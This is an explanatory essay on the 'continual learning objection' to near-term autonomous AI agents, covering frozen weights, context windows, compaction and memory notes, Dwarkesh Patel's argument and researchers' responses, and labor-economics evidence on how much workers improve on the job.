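# The continual learning objection to near-term autonomous AI agents

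## What does an AI agent keep from one task to the next?

The continual learning objection is an argument about how soon AI systems will be able to hold down a job without supervision. It concerns AI agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text and can also operate a computer when connected to suitable software. Proponents of the objection may accept that such an agent can do a good day's work, but they doubt that it gets better at the job by doing it, because the model inside it is the same on the hundredth day as on the first. On this view, the agent would have to be told every morning how the firm books its freight bills, which a new clerk would learn after being told once or twice.

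Whether it really does depends on the machinery around the model, and partly on what one is prepared to call learning.

### What training leaves behind

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. The model takes in text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights and the input text together determine those probabilities.

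The weights begin as random numbers, and training gives them useful values. A training program feeds the network a passage, checks how much probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and works out for every weight which small change would have made that token likelier. With θ for all the weights together and L for the size of the error, one step of training is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

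where the gradient ∇L(θ) records how the error changes as each weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. After an enormous number of such steps, whatever the model can do, from grammar to bookkeeping, sits in the weights. Developers then run further rounds in which, for instance, people's ratings of the model's answers drive the adjustments.

Training stops when developers release the model. Using the model takes only the first half of the training calculation, which turns text into probabilities without computing an error or changing any weights. The AI news publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn* that telling a chat model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Developers keep the weights frozen partly because hostile users could otherwise retrain the model by talking to it, and partly because new training tends to damage old abilities,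 a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Some experiments have let models change their weights during use. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model edit some of its own 27 billion weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), though each session started again from the original weights.

### The context window and the harness

A model with frozen weights can still use new information if somebody puts it in the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The window has to hold standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents and images, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier tool use, and the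 response in progress. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens and its older ones 200,000. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels, so a million is roughly a dozen. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows.

Text in the window can improve a model's performance on a task as well as supply facts. A model shown three invoices with the right account codes will often code a fourth correctly, though nobody has trained it on that firm's codes. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI demonstrated with its model GPT-3 in 2020. The improvement comes entirely from the examples in the window, so it disappears when they are removed.

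A model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to do things such as open a ledger. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a short description of the machine it runs on and the user's request, and sends this to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop continues until the model replies with a message and no tool request.

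Codex resends the entire history at every pass, because it keeps its requests stateless: the server needs no record of the earlier ones in order to answer. So the model carries nothing over even from one minute to the next. An agent can refer to what it did at two o'clock because the harness has put a record of two o'clock in front of the model again. (Providers do save some calculations for the unchanged opening of a prompt. That makes the repetition cheaper, and it leaves the weights alone.)

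### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a firm uses an agent to file supplier invoices. One supplier, a haulier called Harlow, always bills a month late. On Monday the agent books three Harlow invoices to the month printed on them. The manager notices and writes to the agent that Harlow bills late, so its invoices should be booked to the month of delivery. The agent corrects the three entries and gets the next two right. On Tuesday another Harlow invoice arrives.

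If nobody has saved anything and the firm starts a new session, the context window holds the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the new invoice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts every session with a fresh context window. The weights are the same ones that produced Monday's mistake, so the agent will probably make it again. Monday's corrected entries are still in the accounting system, however, and an agent that happened to look through Harlow's past invoices might notice the pattern and follow it. Its success would then depend more on the ledger than on any change in the agent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents in professional work, likewise states that records that persist in the software help work to continue but do not by themselves show that an agent has become more capable.

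The firm could instead leave Monday's session open overnight. The harness then sends Monday's full transcript, including the manager's correction, with Tuesday's first request, and the agent books Harlow correctly through in-context learning. This works until the context window fills. If each invoice and its tool calls take 5,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 200 invoices, and well before it fills, that correction is one sentence among hundreds of pages of routine filing. The correction also exists only in that session. A second copy of the agent, processing other invoices at the same time, has the same weights but has not received it.

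Before the window overflows, the harness can compact the session by replacing the long record with a shorter summary. In the method described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model summarizes the older turns, and developers can choose to keep the latest turns word for word. Tuesday's agent then works from whatever the summary preserved. A reasonable summary of the day, such as "Filed 140 invoices, corrected three entries at the manager's request", would leave out the lesson the agent needs, "Harlow bills late; use the delivery month". Anthropic lets developers write their own summarizing instructions for cases where the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. The replacement may also be unreadable. Codex gets back an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's latent understanding of the conversation, and the harness must keep sending that item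 like everything else.

Lastly, an agent may keep written notes. Anthropic's Claude Code uses both instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes for itself when a user corrects it or states a preference. The harness loads the instruction files and an index of the model's notes at the start of each session, and the model can open the more detailed notes when it needs them. An instruction in the project's main file also survives compaction, because the harness rereads the file from disk afterwards, but an instruction that the manager gave only in conversation may be lost.

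A note about Harlow should therefore prevent the mistake on Tuesday if several conditions hold. The model has to select the correction for saving, which it does not do in every session. The note's wording has to stay correct, whereas "Harlow invoices go to April" describes Monday's entries accurately but will be wrong next month. The note also has to be available to the model, and the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index and keeps the model's notes on one machine. Finally, the model has to follow the note. Anthropic calls such files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or contradict each other.

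### The update rule

All these cases fit one formula, which *Continual Learning Exam* uses to cover every kind of learner from a classical neural network to an office agent. Write θ for the weights, s for the stored state (everything that the learner retains outside the weights, such as notes, saved procedures and records) and e for the experience, including any feedback. An update U takes all of these and returns new weights and a new stored state:

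U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s′), or for short (θ, s, e) → (θ′, s′).

A training step on the day's invoices would change θ. When the weights are frozen, θ′ = θ by definition, and the rule shrinks to

(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′).

Only s can change. If the session stays open, s′ contains the full transcript of Monday. After compaction, it contains the summary. With a note, it contains the old state plus a line about Harlow. If nothing is saved, s′ = s, and Tuesday's agent starts in the same state as Monday's did. It lacks the manager's correction because that was part of e, which was not kept.

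Most of what is in s can affect the agent's work only through the context window. A firm could store ten years of notes at almost no cost, but only the notes that the harness or the model fetches would affect a given task. Programs, which s may also hold, are an exception. If someone turned the manager's correction into a few lines of code that reject any Harlow entry with the wrong month, the check would run whether or not the model followed the note. Claude Code allows checks of this kind, and Anthropic recommends them over written instructions for rules that must hold without exception.

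The formula doesn't require s′ to be better than s, so a mistaken note still counts as an update. It also doesn't require the change to last. Test-time training, for example, adapts a model's weights, or a special adaptive memory, to the current input. *Continual Learning Exam* counts this towards continual learning only when useful adaptations carry over into later interactions. If the weights return to their original values at the end of a session, the agent keeps no more than it would if the harness had emptied its context window.

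### Meanings of "continual learning"

The phrase "continual learning" is older than language models. In 1989 researchers showed that a network trained on one task and then another could lose the first, because the new training overwrote weights that both tasks used. Work in the 1990s set the wider aim of accumulating knowledge so that earlier learning helps later learning. In this tradition, continual learning means updating a network's weights, θ, on a succession of tasks or on shifting data while preserving what the network could already do. A method may also keep some stored state, such as old examples to mix in with the new ones, to protect what the weights have already learned.

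People who build agents often use "continual learning" more broadly, to mean any lasting improvement from experience, by any means. *Continual Learning Exam* defines the term for language-model agents to include updates to the weights, the stored state or both, provided that they aim to improve later performance and preserve useful earlier abilities. Anthropic also uses "learning" broadly, in two cases where no weights change. Its documentation describes notes that let Claude "learn from your corrections", and the blurb for an engineering post on its website describes Claude learning from experience by deciding what is worth remembering.

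Others have in mind the ability to learn as readily as a human colleague does. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the new material without overwriting the old. Present agents do little of this themselves. The memory features of products such as Codex belong on the lowest tier of the five-tier scale in *Continual Learning Exam*, where fixed rules govern what the agent learns from and how it updates. They also show early signs of the next tier, where the agent makes those decisions itself.

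A system can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A network trained on ten tidy datasets in a row, with no loss of earlier skill, has achieved continual learning in the older sense but does not resemble a colleague. An agent that keeps one line about Harlow in a text file barely meets the broad definition. Whether frozen weights and very good notes could ever amount to the colleague is an open question that the formula does not resolve.

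People can agree about what an agent will do and still disagree about whether it has learned. Suppose that the note exists and that on Tuesday the agent books the Harlow invoice correctly. One of the firm's accountants says that the agent has learned from Monday, and her colleague says that it has only read a note. Anthropic's documentation supports her use of the word. His matches that of Transformer, which reserves "learning" for changes to the weights, concludes that a model with frozen weights "can't actually learn from its mistakes", and compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Yet both expect the next Harlow invoice to go to the right month, think the mistake will probably return if somebody deletes the note, and agree that the weights haven't changed since Sunday. They could settle the dispute by using "continual learning"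 for lasting improvement that keeps earlier abilities intact, and saying each time whether the weights, the external memory or both had changed.

They may still disagree about what the agent would do in a new case. Suppose the manager keeps correcting the agent for six months, across forty suppliers that each have their own peculiarities. Then an invoice arrives from a forty-first supplier, which also bills late but isn't mentioned in any note. A clerk with six months in the job would very likely check the delivery date. Whether the agent would too is a question of fact, and they can't answer it by agreeing on what "learning" means.

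## What does the objection claim, and who has made it?

The objection's present form comes largely from Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers at length and has more than a million YouTube followers (Fortune, 2025). In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June, Patel (2025) explained why he had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than some of his guests did. Much of his evidence came from his own production work. AGI is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, though definitions vary, which accounts for some of the disagreement below.

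### A hundred hours of podcast tools

Patel estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to help produce his podcast. He had models rewrite machine-made transcripts for readability, pick out passages to post as clips, and sometimes write an essay with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit language models better than almost any other work. He rated the models "5/10" at them, which he found impressive, but they didn't get better with practice as a person would. Adjusting their standing instructions had little effect, and he had no way to give a model general feedback that it would learn from. So he kept paying a person to rewrite the transcripts, though Claude 4 Opus, one of Anthropic's models, could technically do it.

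Patel's editors, meanwhile, had become extremely good. They had noticed small things for themselves, thought about what the audience liked and what excited him, and changed how they worked. Nobody had set up reinforcement learning for them, in which a program repeatedly attempts a task and the score for each attempt is used to adjust its weights. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies, and that raw intelligence matters less.

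This is weak evidence. One user graded his own experiments, and he didn't report how many attempts the 5 was based on or what his editors would have scored in their first week. A model that is bad at judging clips would also get 5 out of 10, and practice might not fix that. The contrast over time is stronger evidence than the score, because anyone who has used these systems for months can check it against their own experience.

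To explain why better instructions would not help, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down in detail what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, and fails. The teacher then refines the notes for a third. Patel wrote that no child would learn the saxophone this way, but that it is the only way users can teach a language model anything.

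The saxophone analogy is vivid but somewhat loaded. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, whereas a fact like "Harlow bills late" is easy to write down. Each new pupil is also a beginner, while a model starts every session already able to write fluently in most styles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that stored memories, or small sets of extra weights trained on top of the frozen ones, could probably handle the kind of preferences Patel complained of, even if they couldn't produce radical changes. The analogy works best for tacit skills, such as a feel for what makes a clip funny. How much office work depends on such skills is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't settle.

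Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs or so were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, it could make good suggestions for the next one. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

Compaction lets a session run longer by replacing earlier material with a summary. Patel expected such summaries to be brittle for tacit experience, at least outside software engineering, where most of what matters is already text. But his example of a failure came from software. He and Claude Code would work out an optimization with some effort, and after he had the program compact the session, it would often undo the optimization because the summary had left out the reason for it. Summaries can therefore lose important information even in the work that should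 suit them best. However, a comment in the code next to the optimization might have saved it, so the example doesn't rule out other written records as a solution.

### The argument in five premises

Patel did not number his claims. Put in order, they come to this:

1. The weights of a deployed model are frozen.
2. Human workers are valuable mainly because they improve on the job.
3. Prompts, context and notes cannot carry that improvement.
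4. No method of updating weights in use will carry it soon.
5. Work as an autonomous employee requires it.

Therefore no AI agent will work as an autonomous employee soon, where "soon" means, for Patel, the next few years.

Premise 3 rules out improvement through the agent's stored state, and premises 1 and 4 rule it out through the weights, so the agent cannot improve the way a clerk does. The conclusion about employment follows from this and premise 5. The argument does not strictly need premise 2, which only gives a reason to believe premise 5.

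The first premise describes products on sale, so it would become false once a company released a model that updates itself. That alone would change little, because Patel expected a "broken early version" of continual learning to appear well before anything that learns as a person does, and premise 4 would still be true of such a version.

If a good method arrived soon, the objection would hold for the agents of 2025 but not for later ones. Patel argued less for premise 4 than for any other premise he needed. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models. He considered one possibility, a model that turns a manager's general remark into a set of practice problems with checkable answers and trains itself on them, but he thought this sounded "really hard" and did not know how well it would work for other kinds of task. His not seeing a way is weak evidence that none exists,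 especially since he says in the same essay that he is not an AI researcher.

If good notes or a very long context can provide the improvement instead, it doesn't matter that the weights are frozen, and the conclusion no longer follows, even if the other premises are true. Mowshowitz challenges the objection on this point.

Premise 2 fails if most of a worker's value comes from the knowledge and reasoning ability they have on their first day. The conclusion could still be true, because improvement might be indispensable even if it accounts for only a small part of a clerk's value. But Patel would have lost his main reason for believing the conclusion. Premise 5 can fail even if he is right about people. People have to learn a job after they start it, but an agent might start at the level a clerk reaches after six months, or cost so little that the firm accepts that it never improves. In either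 case, the firm would have an autonomous employee that does not learn.

### Employees and economic effects

The objection can be used to argue for a strong conclusion, that no agent will soon work as an autonomous employee, or a weaker one, that AI will change the economy more slowly than enthusiasts expect. The weaker conclusion follows if agents that don't learn are noticeably less useful in many jobs, and it could be true even if some firms employed such agents without supervision.

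Patel drew both conclusions. He wrote that more training data would not help much without progress in continual learning, because the models' inability to build up context would make it "impossible to have them operate as actual employees at your firm". This is the strong conclusion, conditional on premise 4. He drew the weaker one in response to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely, because data on them is easy to collect. Patel answered that if progress stalled, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He did not explain how he reached the figure, and it applies to a hypothetical in which the models stop improving. It is also compatible with enormous upheaval, since the loss of a fifth of a country's office jobs to software would hardly be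 a slow effect.

The strong conclusion is also narrower than it looks. Patel's date for even odds of an agent doing a small firm's taxes from start to finish, a week's work that includes chasing people for receipts, was several years earlier than his date for one that learns on the job like a person. He was denying that agents would be like employees, who are worth more in their sixth month than in their first, but not that they would do long pieces of work alone.

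Patel was not sceptical about AI in the long run. Copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned, which human workers cannot do, so in effect one system would be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, even without further advances in algorithms.

### Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever

In the autumn of 2025, three prominent researchers discussed these claims on Patel's podcast. Each thought language models lacked something important, but they described it differently.

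Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, went further than Patel. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, published in September, he said that language models start "in the wrong place" because they learn from records of what people said and did, never from the consequences of their own actions. To learn during normal work, a system must be able to tell as it works whether it did the right thing. A reinforcement learner can, because the right action is the one that brings reward. Sutton said that a language model in conversation has no such goal, gets no signal about what it should have said, and does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that models do change course within a session, for example when they notice partway through a mathematics problem that their approach is wrong, and that developers already give them the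 goal of solving such problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is largely computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from the world.

He also gave a better argument for premise 2 than Patel's editors provide, which he calls the big world hypothesis. People become useful at work by encountering their own particular part of the world, including its clients and what they like. Nobody could have taught them all of that beforehand because there is too much of it.

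Patel thinks language models could be the foundation for this kind of learning, while Sutton would rather start over. When Patel mentioned "future" agents that learn continually, Sutton answered that they already exist, meaning reinforcement learners. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". If Sutton is right, the objection counts against language models but does not settle how soon another kind of system might do the same work.

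In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent should be thought of as an employee or intern, and that today's agents can't do such a person's work. He said they lack intelligence, handle media other than text poorly, can't use a computer properly, and have no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Solving continual learning alone would therefore not produce the kind of agent he described. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, pointed out how much depends on this definition of an agent. He agreed that agents able to replace people were not coming in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived and were very good at it.

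Karpathy described what is missing more concretely than Patel or Sutton did. He suggested that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils some of it into its weights during sleep. Language models have no such phase. He imagined a process that would review what had happened, generate practice material from it, and train perhaps a small set of extra weights for each person. Unlike Sutton, he would start from a language model, because he thought training on internet text was a crude but workable substitute for evolution, which equips a zebra to run within minutes of birth.

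Karpathy also described a failure much like the ones that annoyed Patel, but explained it differently. While he was writing nanochat, a compact program for building a chatbot, coding agents kept trying to restore a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. He blamed too much memory, saying the models had seen so much typical code that they kept misreading code that wasn't typical. If so, some of what looks like an inability to learn on the job comes from the models' failure to set aside what they learned in training.

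Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November that Patel was right to stress continual learning, so Transformer counts Sutskever as agreeing. But in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever traced the problem to a more basic weakness, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said the models are like the first student, only more so.

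One of Sutskever's examples poses a problem for the objection as Patel framed it. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user asks it to fix the second bug, the model apologizes and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two. In a short session, the whole exchange would stay in the context window, so the model fails to learn from it despite having forgotten nothing. If an agent's failures are of this kind, it might still make poor use of its experience even if it kept all of it, in notes or in weights.

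Sutskever agreed that people rely on continual learning to make up for the huge amount of knowledge they lack, and said that for this reason "a human being is not an AGI". He compared the superintelligence he envisioned to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error. But he did not share Patel's weaker conclusion. He thought AI companies could earn "stupendous revenue" even if present methods stalled. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified his view, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

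### The dilemma of December 2025

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recast the objection as a dilemma. AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments where models learn through reinforcement to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job on their own, he wrote, this "pre-baking" of skills is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. He took the spending as a sign that the companies expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

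Patel illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this answer missed what makes people valuable. The biologist's laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and her small tasks change from week to week. Building a training pipeline for each task would not be worth the money, but the biologist learns them all without one. This example supports premise 2 better than the example of the editors, because it identifies a cost that a firm saves by hiring someone who learns.

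The dilemma is weaker than the example. A company that expects agents to learn on the job in three years still has reason to sell agents with Excel skills until then. Patel considered a related reply, that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than teaching it again at every firm. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but answered that people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to a company. One reader, commenting on the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site, questioned the division into two cases, because practice in enough different environments might itself teach a model to learn. The reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster in use, with no further training.

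Others hope to avoid the problem by automating AI research first. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes how an AI that is superb at research could design a new algorithm that needs very little data, so that nobody would have to collect millions of examples of every job. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He was in effect applying premise 5 to the job of AI researcher, and someone who doubts the premise for other jobs has no reason to accept it there.

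His view had also shifted a little since June, when his essay predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once continual learning was solved. He now expected it to arrive gradually, as in-context learning had, with competitors soon copying whichever company made the first advance. He also expected that after much progress on continual learning, other things would turn out to be missing. He was now treating it as one obstacle in a series, which is closer to Karpathy's list.

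### Work that cannot be rehearsed

In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel acknowledges the opposing case at some length. He wrote that models now solve more ambitious problems over longer stretches within a session, and that perhaps the six months of learning a new employee needs could fit into the context window. He had doubts about this, including that stored context cannot grow forever, but his new argument concerned what a model can practise before deployment.

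Patel tries to explain why models had progressed slowly at operating ordinary websites compared with coding and mathematics, although it is just as easy to check whether an order went through. His explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and let them all attempt the same missing feature repeatedly, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, and Patel thought this particular problem might soon go away. It matters to him because he sees it as a sign of how much repetition the models need. In an earlier essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compared models with people, who once educated do not need a hundred different professors to learn a new programming language.

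For many kinds of work there is nothing to imitate. Building a business, winning a court case, trading at a profit and getting a candidate elected all require dealing with the real world, and the results may take months or years. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed to find out which speech won it. People in these fields have to learn from a few ambiguous episodes, and Patel concluded that AI systems will have to do the same and update their weights with what they learn.

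This version supports premise 2 without relying on a podcast, by arguing that in some jobs the relevant experience can be gained only on the job. But it covers fewer jobs, because much office work takes place in software that a developer could copy, and there the argument from rehearsal has less force. An AI company could build a thousand imitation accounts departments for its agents to practise in. It could not include Harlow's late billing, because it has never heard of Harlow, but it could include suppliers with their own oddities and so train agents to look out for such things. Patel and the companies disagree about how far skills practised this way carry over to a real office, let alone to an election, and he calls this "an open empirical question".

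## How much of a worker's value comes from learning on the job?

The second premise is that people are valuable at work mainly because they improve there. Patel supports it with the example of his editors and with common wisdom. In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he writes that people often describe their employees as net productive only after six months or more. Economists have long measured how workers improve on the job, and their results vary much more than that. In some jobs new workers do most of an experienced colleague's work from the start, and in others they do a small fraction of it.

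### Measured learning curves

*Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) uses records from a company that installs car windshields. Installers there mostly work alone, so the records show each person's output. Output rose by 53 percent over the first eight months, which Shaw and Lazear call a very steep learning curve. Even so, a new installer already produced about two thirds as much as he would eight months later. Much of the improvement may have been in manual skill, however, which makes the result a poor guide to office work.

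*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a job closer to office work. Its 5,172 customer-support workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for an American seller of business software. A chat lasted 40 minutes on average, and the worker spent most of it diagnosing the problem. New workers solved about 1.8 problems an hour. Those who never received AI assistance reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a rise of nearly 40 percent. Some of that rise may come from turnover rather than learning. Industry estimates put turnover in contact centers at 60 percent a year, and if the weaker workers leave first, the average goes up even if nobody improves.

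In other jobs, performance levels off sooner. Kostiuk and Follmann (1989) found that military recruiters improved strongly in their first weeks and then performed at a stable level.

Taken literally, then, the premise is false for the support workers. About 70 percent of an experienced worker's output was there from the start, thanks to schooling, general ability and earlier training. But a firm cares about what is left after costs. Suppose a support worker's pay, equipment and supervision cost the firm what it earns from 1.8 solved problems an hour. A new worker then earns the firm nothing, and an experienced one earns it the value of 0.7 problems an hour, all of it due to learning. Patel's six months could be accurate in this sense even where the learning curve is fairly flat. An AI agent has different costs, so one that doesn't learn on the job could be worth using even at a level of output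 that makes a human novice unprofitable.

Software can be a much more extreme case. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave five real issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from one of its own code repositories to both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR also tried three AI models from 2024 on these issues. Their results were consistent with the success rates METR expected for tasks that take as long as the contractors took, which suggests that an agent resembles a capable newcomer. Five issues is a very small sample, and the maintainers may simply have been better programmers, but a factor of five is hard to explain by talent alone when the contractors were also professionals.

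### What an assistant learned from the transcripts

The support company also introduced an AI assistant, at different times for different workers. A supplier had further trained GPT-3 on past chats, labeled by how quickly they ended and whether they solved the problem, with extra weight on chats by the best performers. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. New workers who had it from their first day solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months and more than 3 after five months. Workers without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* puts the hourly rates after ten months at about 3.2 with the assistant and 2.6 without it.

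People with over a year in the job had no measurable increase in problems solved per hour, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant was passing on the habits of the best workers, who gained little from suggestions based on what they already did. If so, much of what a newcomer would have taken half a year to learn was in the transcripts, and a model that is primitive by today's standards could extract it.

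This is evidence that experience can be captured outside the heads of experienced workers, but it is weaker evidence that an agent with frozen weights could become competent by reading, because the supplier had trained the experience into the weights. The study's records cover 3 million chats, and if each were only 1,000 tokens long, they would fill a million-token context window 3,000 times. The company also had thousands of people doing nearly the same job and a measure of success for each conversation, whereas few employers with a single bookkeeper have comparable data on that job.

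Workers still learned while using the assistant. During system failures, those who had used it for about three months handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only one month were not much faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare, but they fit the paper's explanation that people learned by trying a reply and seeing how the customer responded.

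*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned support staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, to work with or without an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Staff with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but they did not resolve more of the problems. In the American study, the share of chats resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which was statistically insignificant. Both studies give much clearer evidence that the assistant made staff faster than that it helped them solve problems that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

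### What a new employee picks up

A new clerk in the accounts department of the firm that deals with Harlow will learn several different kinds of things in six months, some of which are much easier to learn by reading than others.

Facts about the firm, such as Harlow's late billing, are the easiest to write down and to read. A 200-page handbook is roughly 130,000 tokens, which a model can read in minutes and a clerk in days. But most such facts aren't in any handbook, because nobody thought an outsider would need them, and this slows down both the model and the clerk.

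The manager's preferences are harder to write down, since people often discover what they want only when they see a draft that is wrong. Past drafts with the manager's corrections would show many of these preferences, and an agent could read a year's worth in one session. If nobody kept the drafts, the agent has to wait as long as the clerk does for the manager to react to new ones.

Practiced skill has a general part and a local part. A model already has most of the general part, such as double-entry bookkeeping. The local part is what a clerk uses when a new supplier's invoice looks odd. No document contains this skill, although old invoices and the decisions people made about them may contain the material for learning it. An agent could read those records in minutes, but it is much less certain that it would learn the skill rather than only the examples.

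Relationships and trust are different because they depend largely on what other people think. After six months without a serious mistake, the manager lets the clerk approve payments without a second signature, and Harlow's office picks up the phone when she calls. An agent could read every email she ever sent and still not have her standing. It can earn its own only as fast as other people see it work. But the agent doesn't have to learn anything to earn trust. A manager can come to trust software that never changes, perhaps more easily than software that does, and one copy's good record is evidence about every copy with the same weights. Trust therefore gives the objection little support, even though it may be much of what makes a long-serving employee hard to replace.

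### Tacit knowledge

*The Tacit Dimension* (1966), by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is the standard account of knowledge that is hard to write down. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of a face, which we can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Patel's saxophone pupils fail because playing the instrument also depends on knowledge that is hard to write down.

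Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge was recognizing a face. Computers now do this very well, though nobody ever wrote down how, because they learned from labeled photographs. So a machine may be able to learn a skill that an expert can't explain, if enough of the expert's work is on record. Much so-called tacit knowledge is also easy to explain, and people haven't explained it only because nobody has asked. For an AI agent, whether knowledge can be learned from records or by asking matters more than whether it is tacit.

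A video editor may know what a particular audience will enjoy. She could state some of this, such as that viewers leave during long greetings. She couldn't put the rest into words, but it has left traces in her rough and final cuts and in the figures for when viewers stopped watching. An agent could read all of these in an afternoon, but it would have trouble learning from them because a channel has perhaps a few hundred videos, with different guests and subjects, and the audience's taste changes. The support company's method needed far more repetition than that. The editor can learn from a few hundred examples partly because she gets bored too, whereas a model would have to rely on what it absorbed about human taste in training. The premise looks fairly strong in this case, although it rests more on argument than on measurement.

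A developer's knowledge of why code was written a certain way presents a different problem. A strange line may be there because a customer in 2017 had an old database. An agent can find this fact if somebody recorded it in the note accompanying the change. But a large project has thousands of such lines. The developer remembers the reason for one as soon as she sees it, whereas the agent has to suspect that there is something to look for.

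### METR's trial with experienced developers

The best-known evidence on this second case comes from another METR study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw then decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The measure was

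S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24 percent, and afterwards believed it had been −20 percent. The measured result was +19 percent: with AI allowed, they were slower.

The paper considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of them concern on-the-job knowledge. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. Developers also said in interviews that the tools lacked their undocumented knowledge of the code. One compared the AI to a new contributor, and another described a line that had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility" that the model had no way to detect.

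That developer explained the matter to an interviewer in a couple of sentences, so it was not tacit in Polanyi's sense, but he still found it very hard to supply as context. One reason is probably the volume of material. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, which at ten tokens a line would fill eleven context windows, not counting any history or discussion.

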